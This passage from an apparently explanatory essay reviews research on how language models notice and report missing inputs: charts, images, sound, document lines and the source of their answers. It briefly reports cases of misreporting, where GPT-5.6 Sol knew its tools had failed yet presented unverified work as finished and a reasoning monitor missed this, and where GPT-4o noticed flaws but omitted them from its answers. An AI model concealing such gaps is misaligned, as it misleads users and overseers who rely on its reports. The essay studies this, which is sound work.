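OpenAI lists these results under deception, which it defines as a reply to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. But for the missing charts, the GPT-5.2 card describes the measurement as whether the model attempts an answer, which is not necessarily deceptive by that definition. Suppose a model's reasoning describes a chart with seven bars and it then answers "7". The chart is imaginary, but the answer matches the reasoning, so it isn't deceptive. If the model instead notes in its reasoning that there is no chart, then answers "7" because the user wants an integer, the answer conceals that the model knew the chart was missing.

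The 88.8% may include both cases where the model hasn't noticed the gap and cases where it has noticed but doesn't say so. OpenAI's account of a conflict between two instructions suggests the second kind, since a model can't face that conflict unless it has noticed the gap. But OpenAI also says in the same passage that the model was more willing to "hallucinate" answers, which sounds like the first. "Mirage rate" would be a better name for a figure that counts attempted answers. The user sees the same "7" either way, but a developer needs to know which kind it is because the two need different training.

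Tests with failing tools provide better evidence of the second kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test with unreliable tools in which another model tried to detect dishonest behaviour by reading only GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. OpenAI looked at cases this monitor had missed. Sol recognised in these cases that its tools were unavailable, and sometimes planned to say so, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished. This counts as deception under OpenAI's definition, whether or not a model can intend to deceive. The cases also show that a model can have information about a gap that its report omits.

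A tool failure is often easier for a model to notice than a missing image, because an error message puts text about the problem into the context. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 responded deceptively in 9.1% of tasks with broken browsing tools and in 54% or more of tasks with missing charts. But GPT-5 did about equally well on both, so error messages are not the only thing that matters.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but has no working search tool. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. These are large improvements, but users can't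 tell from a ratio how often to expect a failure, since a fall from 50% to 5% and a fall from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold. OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions against deceptive behaviour that it includes in its own products, so users of those products should see fewer failures. Anthropic's system cards also report tests for what the company calls input hallucination, in which context or a tool is missing.

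Newer models aren't always better at asking for missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of health conversations, the model asked for further information much less than GPT-5.2 did. It was more precise when it already had enough context, but weaker at seeking more when something might be missing. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra promises better judgement, saying that the model uses context to "fill in routine gaps" and asks when the answer could change the outcome. That is sensible for gaps the model has noticed, but with the contract, it would have to notice that pages 7 to 9 were missing before it could decide whether the loss was routine.

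### How much an answer reveals

An answer to a question about a missing chart falsely implies that the chart arrived, so the rates at which models answer without the chart estimate *f* in the formula for the contract example. The rates for o3 and GPT-5, 87% and 9%, happen to be close to the 90% and 10% of the two imaginary models in that example. If both o3 and GPT-5 answer 98% of the questions when the chart is present, an answer from o3 multiplies the odds that the chart arrived by 0.98/0.87, or about 1.1, and an answer from GPT-5 multiplies them by 0.98/0.09, or about 11.

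The 98% is an assumption, because OpenAI's results table doesn't give a rate for the same questions with the charts in place. The missing rate matters less for interpreting a model's answers than for interpreting its denials. Since no model can answer more than 100% of the questions, an answer can't multiply the odds that the model had a chart by more than 1/*f*. For GPT-5.2 under strict output requirements, that limit is about 1.13, so its answers were almost no evidence that it had a chart, however often it answered with the chart in place.

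How much a denial tells us depends heavily on the missing figure, the rate of false denials. GPT-5 correctly says that a chart is missing in 91% of the cases where it is. If it also says so in 2% of the cases where it has the chart, a denial multiplies the odds that the chart is missing by 0.91/0.02, or about 46. If it does so in 20% of those cases, the multiplier is only about 4.6. Rewarding a model for admitting gaps could plausibly make it report gaps that aren't there. A test that always removes the image can't detect this, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

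Accuracy with images gives a rough lower limit on the share of questions a model answers when it has the images. GPT-5.1 got 76.0% of the MMMU-Pro questions right with images, so it answered at least that share. But this limit is weak, and the prompt in that experiment required an answer anyway.

Like the CharXiv test, Phantom-0 can't show how often a model doubts an image that it did receive, because it contains no matching questions with images. Both tests also record only what a model's answer implies about whether it received an image. Nobody asked o3 whether it had received the chart. A model that answers out of habit might still say no if asked directly, or it might say yes, having just described the chart.

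### Missing lines in a document

Like the contract that has lost only three of its twenty pages, the documents in AbsenceBench, Fu and colleagues' test of deleted lines, are only partly missing. In each of its 4,302 tasks, the model receives a complete document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and must list exactly the missing lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and sets of proposed changes to computer code, and the two versions together average about 5,000 tokens. In the poetry tasks, the model is told that a student is reciting the poem from memory and may have missed some lines.

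The score, called F1, combines the share of the lines the model lists that are really missing with the share of the missing lines that it lists. A model that copied out the whole poem would find every missing line but score badly, because most of its list would be wrong. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
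| Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A simple program that compares the copies line by line could solve every task. The comparisons between conditions now matter more than these old scores.

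For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into the documents, as often as they had previously deleted lines, and asked three models to find them. The models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes, far above their scores for deletions. So neither the length of the documents nor the number of edits explains the low scores on deletions. Inserted lines are easier to find partly because they look out of place in a poem, but the result also fits the idea that a deletion leaves nothing in the input for the model's attention to act on.

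Replacing each deleted line with ten underscores also raised the scores, though less than the words "missing line" did. Claude-3.7-Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 with the words and to 81.3 with the underscores. Underscores don't explicitly indicate that anything is missing, although a reader may take them for a blank to fill in. They helped Claude almost as much as the words did, which suggests that its improvement came mainly from having something in the place of the gap. The words had a clearer advantage for the other two models in this experiment.

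Extra reasoning helped less, raising scores by 7.9% for the two models that the researchers ran with and without it. It used about 8,000 additional tokens per task, more than the average length of both copies together. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document to find the gaps. When the instructions came after the two copies, Claude-3.7-Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1, perhaps because the model processed both copies before the instructions specified what to look for.

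Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least on poems and numbers. If the same is true of contracts, they would do worse on the contract because its gap is small. Fu and colleagues suggest that when many lines are deleted, the missing lines are often consecutive, so a model can recite the original until it reaches a line that is still there, whereas with few deletions it has to stop and start more often.

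Lower scores when fewer lines are missing don't by themselves show that small gaps are harder to notice, because the scoring could produce this pattern without any change in ability. For example, a model might find 80% of the missing lines and wrongly list 5% of the lines that are present, however many are missing. In a 100-line poem with 50 lines missing, it would list 40 correctly and 2.5 wrongly on average, for a score of about 86. With ten lines missing, it would list eight correctly and 4.5 wrongly on average, and the score would drop to about 71.

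AbsenceBench is also easier than the contract case because the model gets a warning that lines may be missing, along with the complete original. A user who asks about the notice period provides neither, and if the model had a complete copy, it could read clause 8.2. Fu and colleagues accept that their test may overestimate how well models handle omissions in realistic situations, and that even solving it would not show that a model can handle them well.

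## Experiments that ask a model what its answer rested on

Asadi and colleagues measured mirage rates, which show how often models answer without an image, but did not ask the models what their answers rested on. A user who knows that pages 7 to 9 of the contract are missing could ask a model whether those pages would change its answer. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim asked ten models questions of this kind and checked their replies by running them with the missing input restored.

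### Predicting the effect of a missing input

The ten models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each problem had two inputs. In the largest task, these were a film's plot summary and its poster, and the model had to pick the film's genres from a list of 23.

When a model gets only the plot summary, it is told that it was not shown the poster. It must give the genres, predict which genres it would give if it had also seen the poster, and judge whether the summary is enough to determine the genres. In a separate run, the same model gets both inputs and gives the genres again.

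The dataset classes *2001: A Space Odyssey* as adventure, mystery and science fiction. Suppose a model given only the plot summary answers "mystery, science fiction" and reports that the summary is sufficient and that the poster would not change its answer. When it is given the poster as well, it answers "adventure, mystery, science fiction".

This film doesn't count towards the predicted change rate, which is the share of items for which a model predicts that its answer would change, but it does count towards the executed change rate, which is the share for which the answer does change. The film is also a silent sufficiency failure, because the model called the summary sufficient and then changed its answer. It would be one even if the second answer were worse, since the test compares a model's answers with each other, not with the correct genres.

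Two other tasks give the same mathematical information in two forms. In one, the model must determine from a function's formula or graph whether the function is even, odd or neither. In the other, it must find the maximum flow through a network from a table or a drawing. The last task splits the six camera views around a car into two sets of three and asks multiple-choice questions about the scene.

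For each task, the table gives medians over 20 settings, one for each combination of model and choice of input to withhold. Precision is the share of "not enough" verdicts where the answer changed. Recall is the share of changed answers that the model had marked "not enough".

| Task | Predicted change | Executed change | Said "not enough" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
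| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| Network flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 100% | 58.6% |

Executed change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, restoring the input changed nothing.

Javadov and colleagues conclude that "not enough" is a precise verdict that models give too rarely. Calling it precise is too generous for films, where the verdict was right 77.6% of the time. That is only slightly better than a model would do by giving the verdict at random, because 70.1% of all the answers changed. As far as medians can be combined, the verdict multiplies the odds of a change by about 1.5. It is much stronger evidence in the driving task, because fewer than a third of the answers changed there. But that task has only 55 questions, so a typical setting contains about nine such verdicts.

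In the two mathematical tasks, models that said "enough" were right that they had the necessary information, because the drawing of a network contains everything the table does, but they were wrong about their own ability to use it. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest models, solved 71.9% of the network problems from the table and 21.9% from the drawing, so it couldn't reliably get the answer from the drawing even though no information was missing.

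### How much of the gap comes from the test

Each model ran under two prompts, one that asked only for an answer and one that also asked for the self-report. Among the open-weight models, switching prompts with the input unchanged changed a median of 59.8% of the film answers. Restoring the missing input under the answer-only prompt changed 60.6%. So the film results may depend more on how easily these models' genre lists change than on what the poster or the plot adds. This problem is smaller in the other tasks. For network flow, switching prompts changed 17.4% of the answers and restoring the input changed 26.0%.

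Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate changes caused by the information in the restored input from changes that any different input might have caused. They count both as changes the model failed to predict. This is a fair way to test self-prediction, but a user who asks whether page 8 matters wants to know whether the information on that page would change the answer.

The results for films also depend on how "change" is defined. The main results count one added genre as a change. If two lists instead count as the same when at least 75% of the genres in either list appear in both, the median executed change for the open-weight models falls from 72.1% to 62.9%. The lists for *2001* share two genres out of three, so the film would still count as changed. At a threshold of 50% it would not, and the median falls to 22.1%, against a predicted 0.4%. That threshold is too loose,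 because a model could double its list from two genres to four without this counting as a change. Executed change still exceeded predicted change in every setting, so the underestimate is real, though its size on films is uncertain.

A more obvious objection is that the prompt encouraged models to give the same list again. It described an unchanged list as "the expected answer whenever the poster image would add nothing". A model might follow this hint without assessing the poster at all.

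The researchers tested this with four other wordings on two of the larger open-weight models. When they removed the hint, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, while executed change was 68.8%. The hint therefore accounts for over a third of the gap on films. Across all tasks and the four new wordings, executed change exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons, equalled it in eight and fell below it in four, by at most 6.9 percentage points. On network flow, neither model predicted any change under any wording. The prompt's wording therefore doesn't explain the direction of the error, but it does affect the size of the gap, so anyone quoting that size should also quote the prompt.

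The main runs also had reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, two small Gemma models showed about the same gap overall, but one of them said "not enough" far more often when it had only a poster (56.7% of items, up from 5.9%). The precision of these verdicts was 94.6%, but this is little evidence of better self-knowledge. Restoring the plot summary changed 92.5% of the answers, so verdicts given at random would have been nearly as precise.

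### What a verdict of "enough" says about receipt

These verdicts are sufficiency reports, and the prompt named the missing input, so the models' mistakes can't come from confusing a completion with real input. The experiment therefore neither supports nor undermines the argument from indistinguishability.

The study suggests that a model reading an incomplete contract may misjudge whether the missing pages matter, even when someone has pointed out the gap. If the model says that pages 7 to 9 seem to be missing but that this doesn't affect the notice period, the user should take the warning seriously and give the reassurance little weight.

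Javadov and colleagues also gave models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each one alone. For 38.0% of the film items, neither input alone led to the answer the models gave with both, but the models' reports implied this for only 14.3%. Here too, unstable genre lists may explain part of the difference.

Models did better at locating evidence. The driving questions are labelled with the camera view that supports the answer. When a model's account singled out one of the two sets of cameras, that set contained the supporting view in 283 of 291 cases (97.3%). Such accounts can help a reader find the evidence, but they don't establish that the answer came from it, because a model can search both sets after answering for something that fits. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) draws the same distinction between a source report and a judgement that a document supports an answer,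 and it examines models' internals to find what produces the report.

### Telling supplied words from invented ones

A user who asks a model about a contract and gets the answer "thirty days" may ask three turns later where the figure came from. The model then has to tell its own words from the contract's. In people, this would be called reality monitoring. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of it for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families.

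The test uses pairs of related words. For some pairs, the model receives both words and must copy the second. For others, it receives only the first and must come up with the second. The model later labels each second word as given or self-generated and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. It writes out the second word either way, so checking whether the word appears in its output wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

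When the question came straight after each pair, all six models recognised their own words every time, but a model that always answered "mine" would also get a perfect score on those pairs. The supplied words were harder for some models. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B, one of the smallest models, correctly identified only 47.9% of them, about the same as guessing.

Some mistakes about supplied words began when the model wrote down a different word from the one it had received. Gemma 3 12B did this for 63.2% of supplied words when it had to do the whole task in one turn. If it then called the word its own, that was arguably true of the word it had written, though not of the one it had received.

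In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about where the words came from. Without feedback on their answers, they now correctly attributed 76.3% of the supplied words to the user, but they also attributed 61.5% of their own words to the user. They were therefore only slightly more likely to say the user had supplied a word when that was true, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

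It is more dangerous for a model to say that its own guess came from the input than to call something in the input a guess. If the contract says thirty days and the model calls the figure a guess, the user wastes a minute checking page 8. If the model guessed the figure and says it came from the contract, the user may give notice sixty days too late. Neither the user nor the model has an obvious reason to recheck a figure that seems to come from the contract.

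The reversal between the two experiments mostly reflects a change in the models' default answer. Ranjan and colleagues calculated *d*′, which measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of word regardless of a preference for one answer. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0, and most of the models scored close to that without feedback. In 376 of 400 conversations, one version of Gemma 3 27B wrongly said that all its own words had been supplied.

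Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a *d*′ of about 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones. A model with a *d*′ of 2.0 and no preference for either answer would be right about 84% of the time. The group averages therefore combine one model that could do the task with several that mostly couldn't.

After the delay, the models' confidence did not depend on whether their answers were right. Telling the models after each answer whether it was correct had mixed effects. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3 70B became slightly more accurate, but its confidence then tended to be higher when it was wrong. Gemma 3 12B began to mix up the two sources more often than it would have by guessing.

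These results can't establish how often current frontier models make the same mistake. The six models are much weaker and may have failed at tasks a stronger model can do easily, such as copying a word. The researchers also left the context length at their software's default. If any of the longer conversations exceeded that length, the models would have been judging words that were no longer in their context.

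A model whose whole conversation fits in its context can look up who wrote a word first, so the task is more like searching a transcript than like human recall. Frontier models are good at searching text, so they would probably do much better on the same word pairs. They lose that advantage when software compacts a long conversation into a summary. For example, the summary might include "notice period: thirty days" but omit the turn in which the model made the figure up.

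Labels help models keep sources apart when the sources are still available to them. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 open models an image with a caption that described something else, and asked what was in one or the other. The best models nearly always reported from the source they were asked about, though many smaller ones were unreliable. When the researchers removed or swapped the labels that marked the image and the caption, three of the best models still reported the image well, but their reports of the caption fell to about chance. An image is recognisable without a label, but two pieces of text are harder to tell apart. The model's own earlier answer and an extract from the contract are both text, so labelling them clearly in a summary could help the model distinguish them.

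### Asking directly about a problem

Models may pass over a problem just because nobody asks about it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 654 images, each paired with a request that had a hidden flaw. For example, a request might refer to a frying pan in a kitchen that didn't have one. Other requests were ambiguous, relied on contradictory information or were impossible to carry out.

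The researchers first gave six models the request alone, then asked a yes-or-no question about the flaw. OpenAI's o3 pointed out 31.5% of the flaws unprompted and answered 83.5% of the direct questions correctly. GPT-4o's rates were 35.4% and 65.1%. When the flaw was a missing object, o3's rates were 28.2% and 96.5%.

These figures overstate what asking achieves, because the test has no matching cases in which the object is present. The right answer to the question about missing objects was always no. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, also got 96.5% of these right, but only 3.3% of the contradictions, where the right answer was always yes. It was probably saying no to nearly everything. That can't fully explain o3's results, because o3 scored at least 75% on all four kinds of flaw, two of which needed a yes and two a no. But the test doesn't show how often o3 would say there was no pan when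 there was one.

Even if direct questions work, someone has to think to ask them. A user who asks "Is page 8 there?" already suspects a problem and is telling the model where to look.

The models sometimes found the flaw but left it out of their answers. When Yan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, did the same thing in the cases where it noticed a broken tool but reported the work as finished.

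The researchers then let models ask a clarifying question before answering. o3 did so for only 13.8% of the requests, though nearly all its questions were about the flaw. When it was required to ask, 94.6% of its questions were about the flaw. Requiring a question worked well on this set, where every request had something wrong with it. In ordinary use most requests are fine, and a model that must ask a question may ask about a problem that doesn't exist.

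An instruction can have a similar effect to a direct question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a small test in which the reference material covered only part of what the user asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With that instruction, Llama also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts the material did cover, but Haiku did not.

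This is strong evidence that much gap-filling is a habit that developers and users can switch off. In the contract example, switching it off would probably stop the model from guessing thirty days. The user could still be unaware that pages were missing, because a model that relies only on the seventeen pages it received may report that the contract specifies no notice period.

In one experiment, a model reported what was in a photograph more accurately when asked a direct question than when asked for a caption. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, planted the idea of an absent object in Gemma 3 27B while it processed a photograph. They did this by adding to its activations a pattern computed from its response to a picture of the object. The model's captions mentioned the planted object for 87% of the photographs. When they asked whether the object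 was in the image, the model said yes for only 12% to 19%, compared with 7% when they planted nothing. For objects that really were in the photographs, it said yes 96% of the time. A yes to the direct question was therefore at least five times as likely for an object that was present as for a planted one, which makes it much stronger evidence than a mention in the caption.

The researchers also told the same model that they might plant "thoughts" in it and asked it to separate these from what it saw, and its reports were fragile. With a blank grey image and a different way of planting the concept, it correctly reported the concept as a planted thought in 34.7% of trials and mistakenly as something it saw in 22.7%. When they asked about planted thoughts before asking what the model saw, it never identified a planted thought correctly. When they removed a sentence saying that thoughts are separate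 from the image, it claimed to see the concept in 65% of trials. Nobody plants concepts in a deployed model like this, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary use, but they show that a model's account of where something came from can depend heavily on how it is asked.

### Questions with and without the input

No published study appears to have asked models whether a file had arrived, both when it had and when it hadn't. The closest is *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could tell if a video had sound. It used clips of falls, crashes and other accidents, with the original soundtrack and with silence in its place.

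The table shows each model's accuracy in both conditions. If every error on a silent clip was a claim that there was sound, the error rate on silent clips is *f*, and the last column shows the upper limit on the likelihood ratio, 1/*f*.

| Model | Correct with sound | Correct when silent | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100.0% | 13.4% | 1.15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 1.23 |
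| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3% | 2.1% | 1.02 |
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 66.2% | 4.2% | 1.04 |

For five of the six models, a claim to hear sound was almost no evidence that sound was present. Denials from Gemini and MiniCPM-o-4.5 were much more informative, because in this test neither model ever denied sound that was present. Both behave like the poor model in the contract example.

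Accident videos are good for showing this weakness because viewers strongly expect a crash to make a noise. Models would presumably do better on a silent clip of someone reading. But a contract of this type creates an equally strong expectation of a notice period, since nearly all of them have one.

Training can change both rates, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* measures the drawback that OpenAI's missing-chart results left unresolved. The researchers trained models on each question with the right image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and rewarded answers only when the image was the right one. On 1,000 new questions, the models answered as if a blank or wrong image were the right one in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases before training and 2.9% to 18.1% after.

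In return, the trained models rejected some valid images, between 3.5% and 25.0% of them across four training runs of the same model. If a model declines 90% of the time when the image is blank or wrong, a refusal multiplies the odds that the image is bad by about 26 when the model also rejects 3.5% of valid images, and by 3.6 when it rejects 25.0%. A user could not tell from a refusal which of the four versions they had.

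After training, the models no longer mistook blank images for real ones. Their remaining errors were mostly on real images of the right kind, but not the ones the question was about. The equivalent in the contract example would be receiving page 8 of a draft that the parties later revised. The model could correctly report having a page 8 with a clause 8.2, but the notice period in it would still be wrong.

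Both rates can also vary within a single model depending on the question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked four open models questions about scenes without supplying any images, and counted a refusal only if the model said that it needed the image. Three models never refused. Gemma 4 31B refused all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial layout, but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count something. Its *f* was therefore about 0%, 2% and 97% respectively. A developer who tested this model only on spatial questions would conclude that it reliably reports a missing image, although it rarely does so when asked to count.

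## Measurements inside models

Gemma 4 31B may have detected that the image was missing even when it made up counts for a scene, because it nearly always reported the missing image when asked about layout. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model's activations indicate that the image is missing, whatever the model answers.

Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier that they train to detect a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

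### Black images

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open models 1,000 questions about images, once with the right image and once with a black rectangle of the same size. They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two conditions apart. In all nine models, the best layer's probe was right at least 99% of the time.

The models' answers varied far more. Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer to 1.1% of the questions with a black image, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to 45.8%, Pixtral-12B to 91.0% and Molmo2-4B to 99.4%. A model can therefore have a nearly perfect internal difference and almost any value of *f*.

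This counts against premise 2 of the argument from indistinguishability, since these models plainly processed a black image differently from a real one. But this is an easy case because a black rectangle is still an image, and a very unusual one, which made the activations almost certain to differ. The three missing pages of the contract, by contrast, put nothing into the context.

Hong and Quan also checked whether the difference reached the models' output. They measured how much more probable sentences such as "The image is completely black" became when the image was black. In 28.1% of the 9,000 model-question pairs, such a sentence became much more probable and the black image also shifted the model's other predictions, but the model still made up an answer. Two people independently read a sample of these answers. In 20 of the 25 cases where they agreed, they found no sign in the answer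 that anything was wrong with the image.

Earlier versions of the paper gave the share as 75.9% because they counted many explicit refusals as made-up answers, so it matters which version a quoted figure comes from.

### Answers that ignore the image

A model can also receive an image and give the answer it would have given without one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tested whether this can be detected from the model's activations. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model declined to answer without the image. They set aside unclear cases.

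A probe trained on such examples might only learn which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. A model without an X-ray might answer "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" but decline to answer when the wording changes slightly. The two versions form a pair with the same image, nearly the same question and opposite labels.

The table shows the scores of a linear probe trained on these pairs. The probe read the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a model reads from and adds to. The last column shows the scores of a classifier that used only the words of the model's replies. Guessing would score 50%.

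| Benchmark | Model | Linear probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | Ovis2.5-2B | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | Ovis2.5-2B | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | Ovis2.5-2B | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes detected a similar signal in the attention heads and the other main components of each layer. They detected none in the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers before the language model combines it with the question. This is unsurprising, because both members of a pair have the same image and the encoder never receives the question.

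The probe beat the words-only classifier in every row, but sometimes only narrowly. That classifier uses only which words and two-word phrases a reply contains, so a better text classifier might close some of the gap. The radiology results are reasonable evidence of an internal signal. The other results are weak evidence, and the Ovis set for MedXpertQA contained only 18 paired examples.

Another kind of probe, which used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, reached 96% to 97% on radiology. Ben-Levi and colleagues recommend such probes as detectors, but the labels depend on how the model replied without the image. If the activations without the image include those from that reply, as they seem to, the probe's input contains information about the refusal that determined the label. Anyone who has run the model both ways could compare the two replies instead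 of using a probe.

### Language habits or false images

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores visual information and answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. This resembles the distinction between a patient with Anton syndrome who just says what seems likely and one who mistakes mental images for sight.

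The evidence comes from comparing benchmarks. The probes did best on radiology, perhaps because one kind of mirage dominates there. A mixture of two kinds would be harder to detect with a single set of weights. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like radiology questions as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

The researchers also measured how much the wording of a question helped Ovis find the correct answer, *a*:

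PHI = log *p*(*a* | question) − log *p*(*a* | "What is the answer?")

The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) is positive when the question's text makes the correct answer more probable. It averaged 1.20 for MMMU-Pro and 0.30 for MedXpertQA, but −0.41 for radiology, where the text made the correct answer less probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that radiology mirages come mostly from false images, because the text helps so little.

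That inference is shaky. PHI concerns only the correct answer, and a habit of language can just as easily favour a wrong one. Radiology questions also resemble one another more than questions from many university subjects do, which might by itself make probing easier. When the researchers trained probes on the other two benchmarks using only questions that seemed to need the image, accuracy did not improve, although this restriction should have removed many of the mirages that come from text. They reply that people and models differ in which questions they need an image for. Nobody has yet found a false X-ray in a model's activations, and the researchers call the existence of two kinds of mirage a hypothesis.

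### Paris, Tokyo and the source of an answer

Researchers can use a probe to show that information is present in a model's activations, but they have to change the activations to find out whether a report depends on it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues did this by changing the KV cache. As a model processes each token, it stores a key vector and a value vector in this cache at every layer. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to take information from them. The same word gets different vectors depending on what came before it, so researchers can alter what a model has stored about a conversation without changing any of its words.

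Each conversation starts with a one-sentence document, followed by a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The model must answer from the document if the document is relevant, even if it is false, and otherwise from its own knowledge. It then labels the source of its answer as "context" (the document) or "knowledge".

| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
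| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

The model might report an answer's source by rereading the document, by checking whether it could have answered without it, or by using some trace of how it produced the answer.

To test whether models reread the document, the researchers let a model read that the capital is Tokyo and answer "Tokyo". Before asking where the answer came from, they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada. All four models still replied "context" every time, although they could quote the new sentence about Canada when asked. A model that had answered "Paris" from its own knowledge also kept replying "knowledge" after the researchers inserted a document stating that the capital is Paris.

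They then took two conversations in which the model had answered "Paris", one with the document about Paris and one with the sentence about snow, and copied the cached question and answer from one into the other. The document and every other word stayed the same, but in every eligible case, for all four models, the report now matched the conversation the cache came from. Copying from a conversation with the same kind of document never changed a report. The model can't have been judging the answer against its own knowledge, because the answer was "Paris" before and after.

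Finally, the researchers looked for the part of the cache responsible. They averaged the difference in values between conversations with supporting documents and conversations with irrelevant ones. They then added this difference to, or subtracted it from, the cached question and answer in new conversations about different kinds of facts. Adding or subtracting three times the average difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports in the two smaller models, the only ones tested this way. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

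Three times the natural difference is a large change, and at its natural size the same change reversed between 0% and 42.6% of reports. But in a further test without amplification, the researchers copied only the part of the other conversation's keys and values that lay along the fitted directions, and this reversed 97.9% of reports in one model and 100% in the other. When they copied the whole cache of the question and answer but held that part fixed, almost no reports changed.

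When the researchers applied the same directions while the model was still answering, with instructions that favoured the opposite source, 51% to 85% of answers switched, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris".

### A real trace that can mislead

In these experiments, a source report depended on something the model had stored while it was answering, so it was more than a guess about what would sound plausible. This is somewhat surprising, since a model with the whole conversation in its context could have looked the answer up in the document instead.

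The report relies on the trace, so an error in the trace can make the report wrong. After a transplant, a model with the sentence about Paris in its context and "Paris" as its answer would report that the answer came from its own knowledge. The sentence and the answer were enough to show that the document was relevant, but the report did not reflect this.

A model can also still report "context" as the source of its answer after the document has been deleted. The report is correct about how the model got the answer, but a user could easily take it to mean that the model still has the document. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B to repeat a deleted document, it reconstructed one from its own answer in 26.2% of cases, so a model can report its source correctly and still fill in the missing text.

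Ordinary software would probably produce a different result, because it usually recomputes the cache for everything after a deleted passage. The cache for the question and answer would then reflect a conversation without the document. Based on the transplant results, the model might then attribute the answer to its own knowledge, but the researchers did not test this.

The four models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than frontier models, and each conversation was under 300 tokens long. The document edits and transplants worked almost as well with Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache. The researchers used only one wording of the source question and kept only conversations in which the model had initially given the expected answer and source report. This selection was sensible for finding the mechanism, but it means the 100%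 figure doesn't measure how often source reports are correct.

It is also unclear what the trace records. With the document about Paris, the model could have answered from the document or from memory. The word "context" might mean that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was available. Afendulev and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by keeping the document fixed and changing the instructions, but their results were inconclusive.

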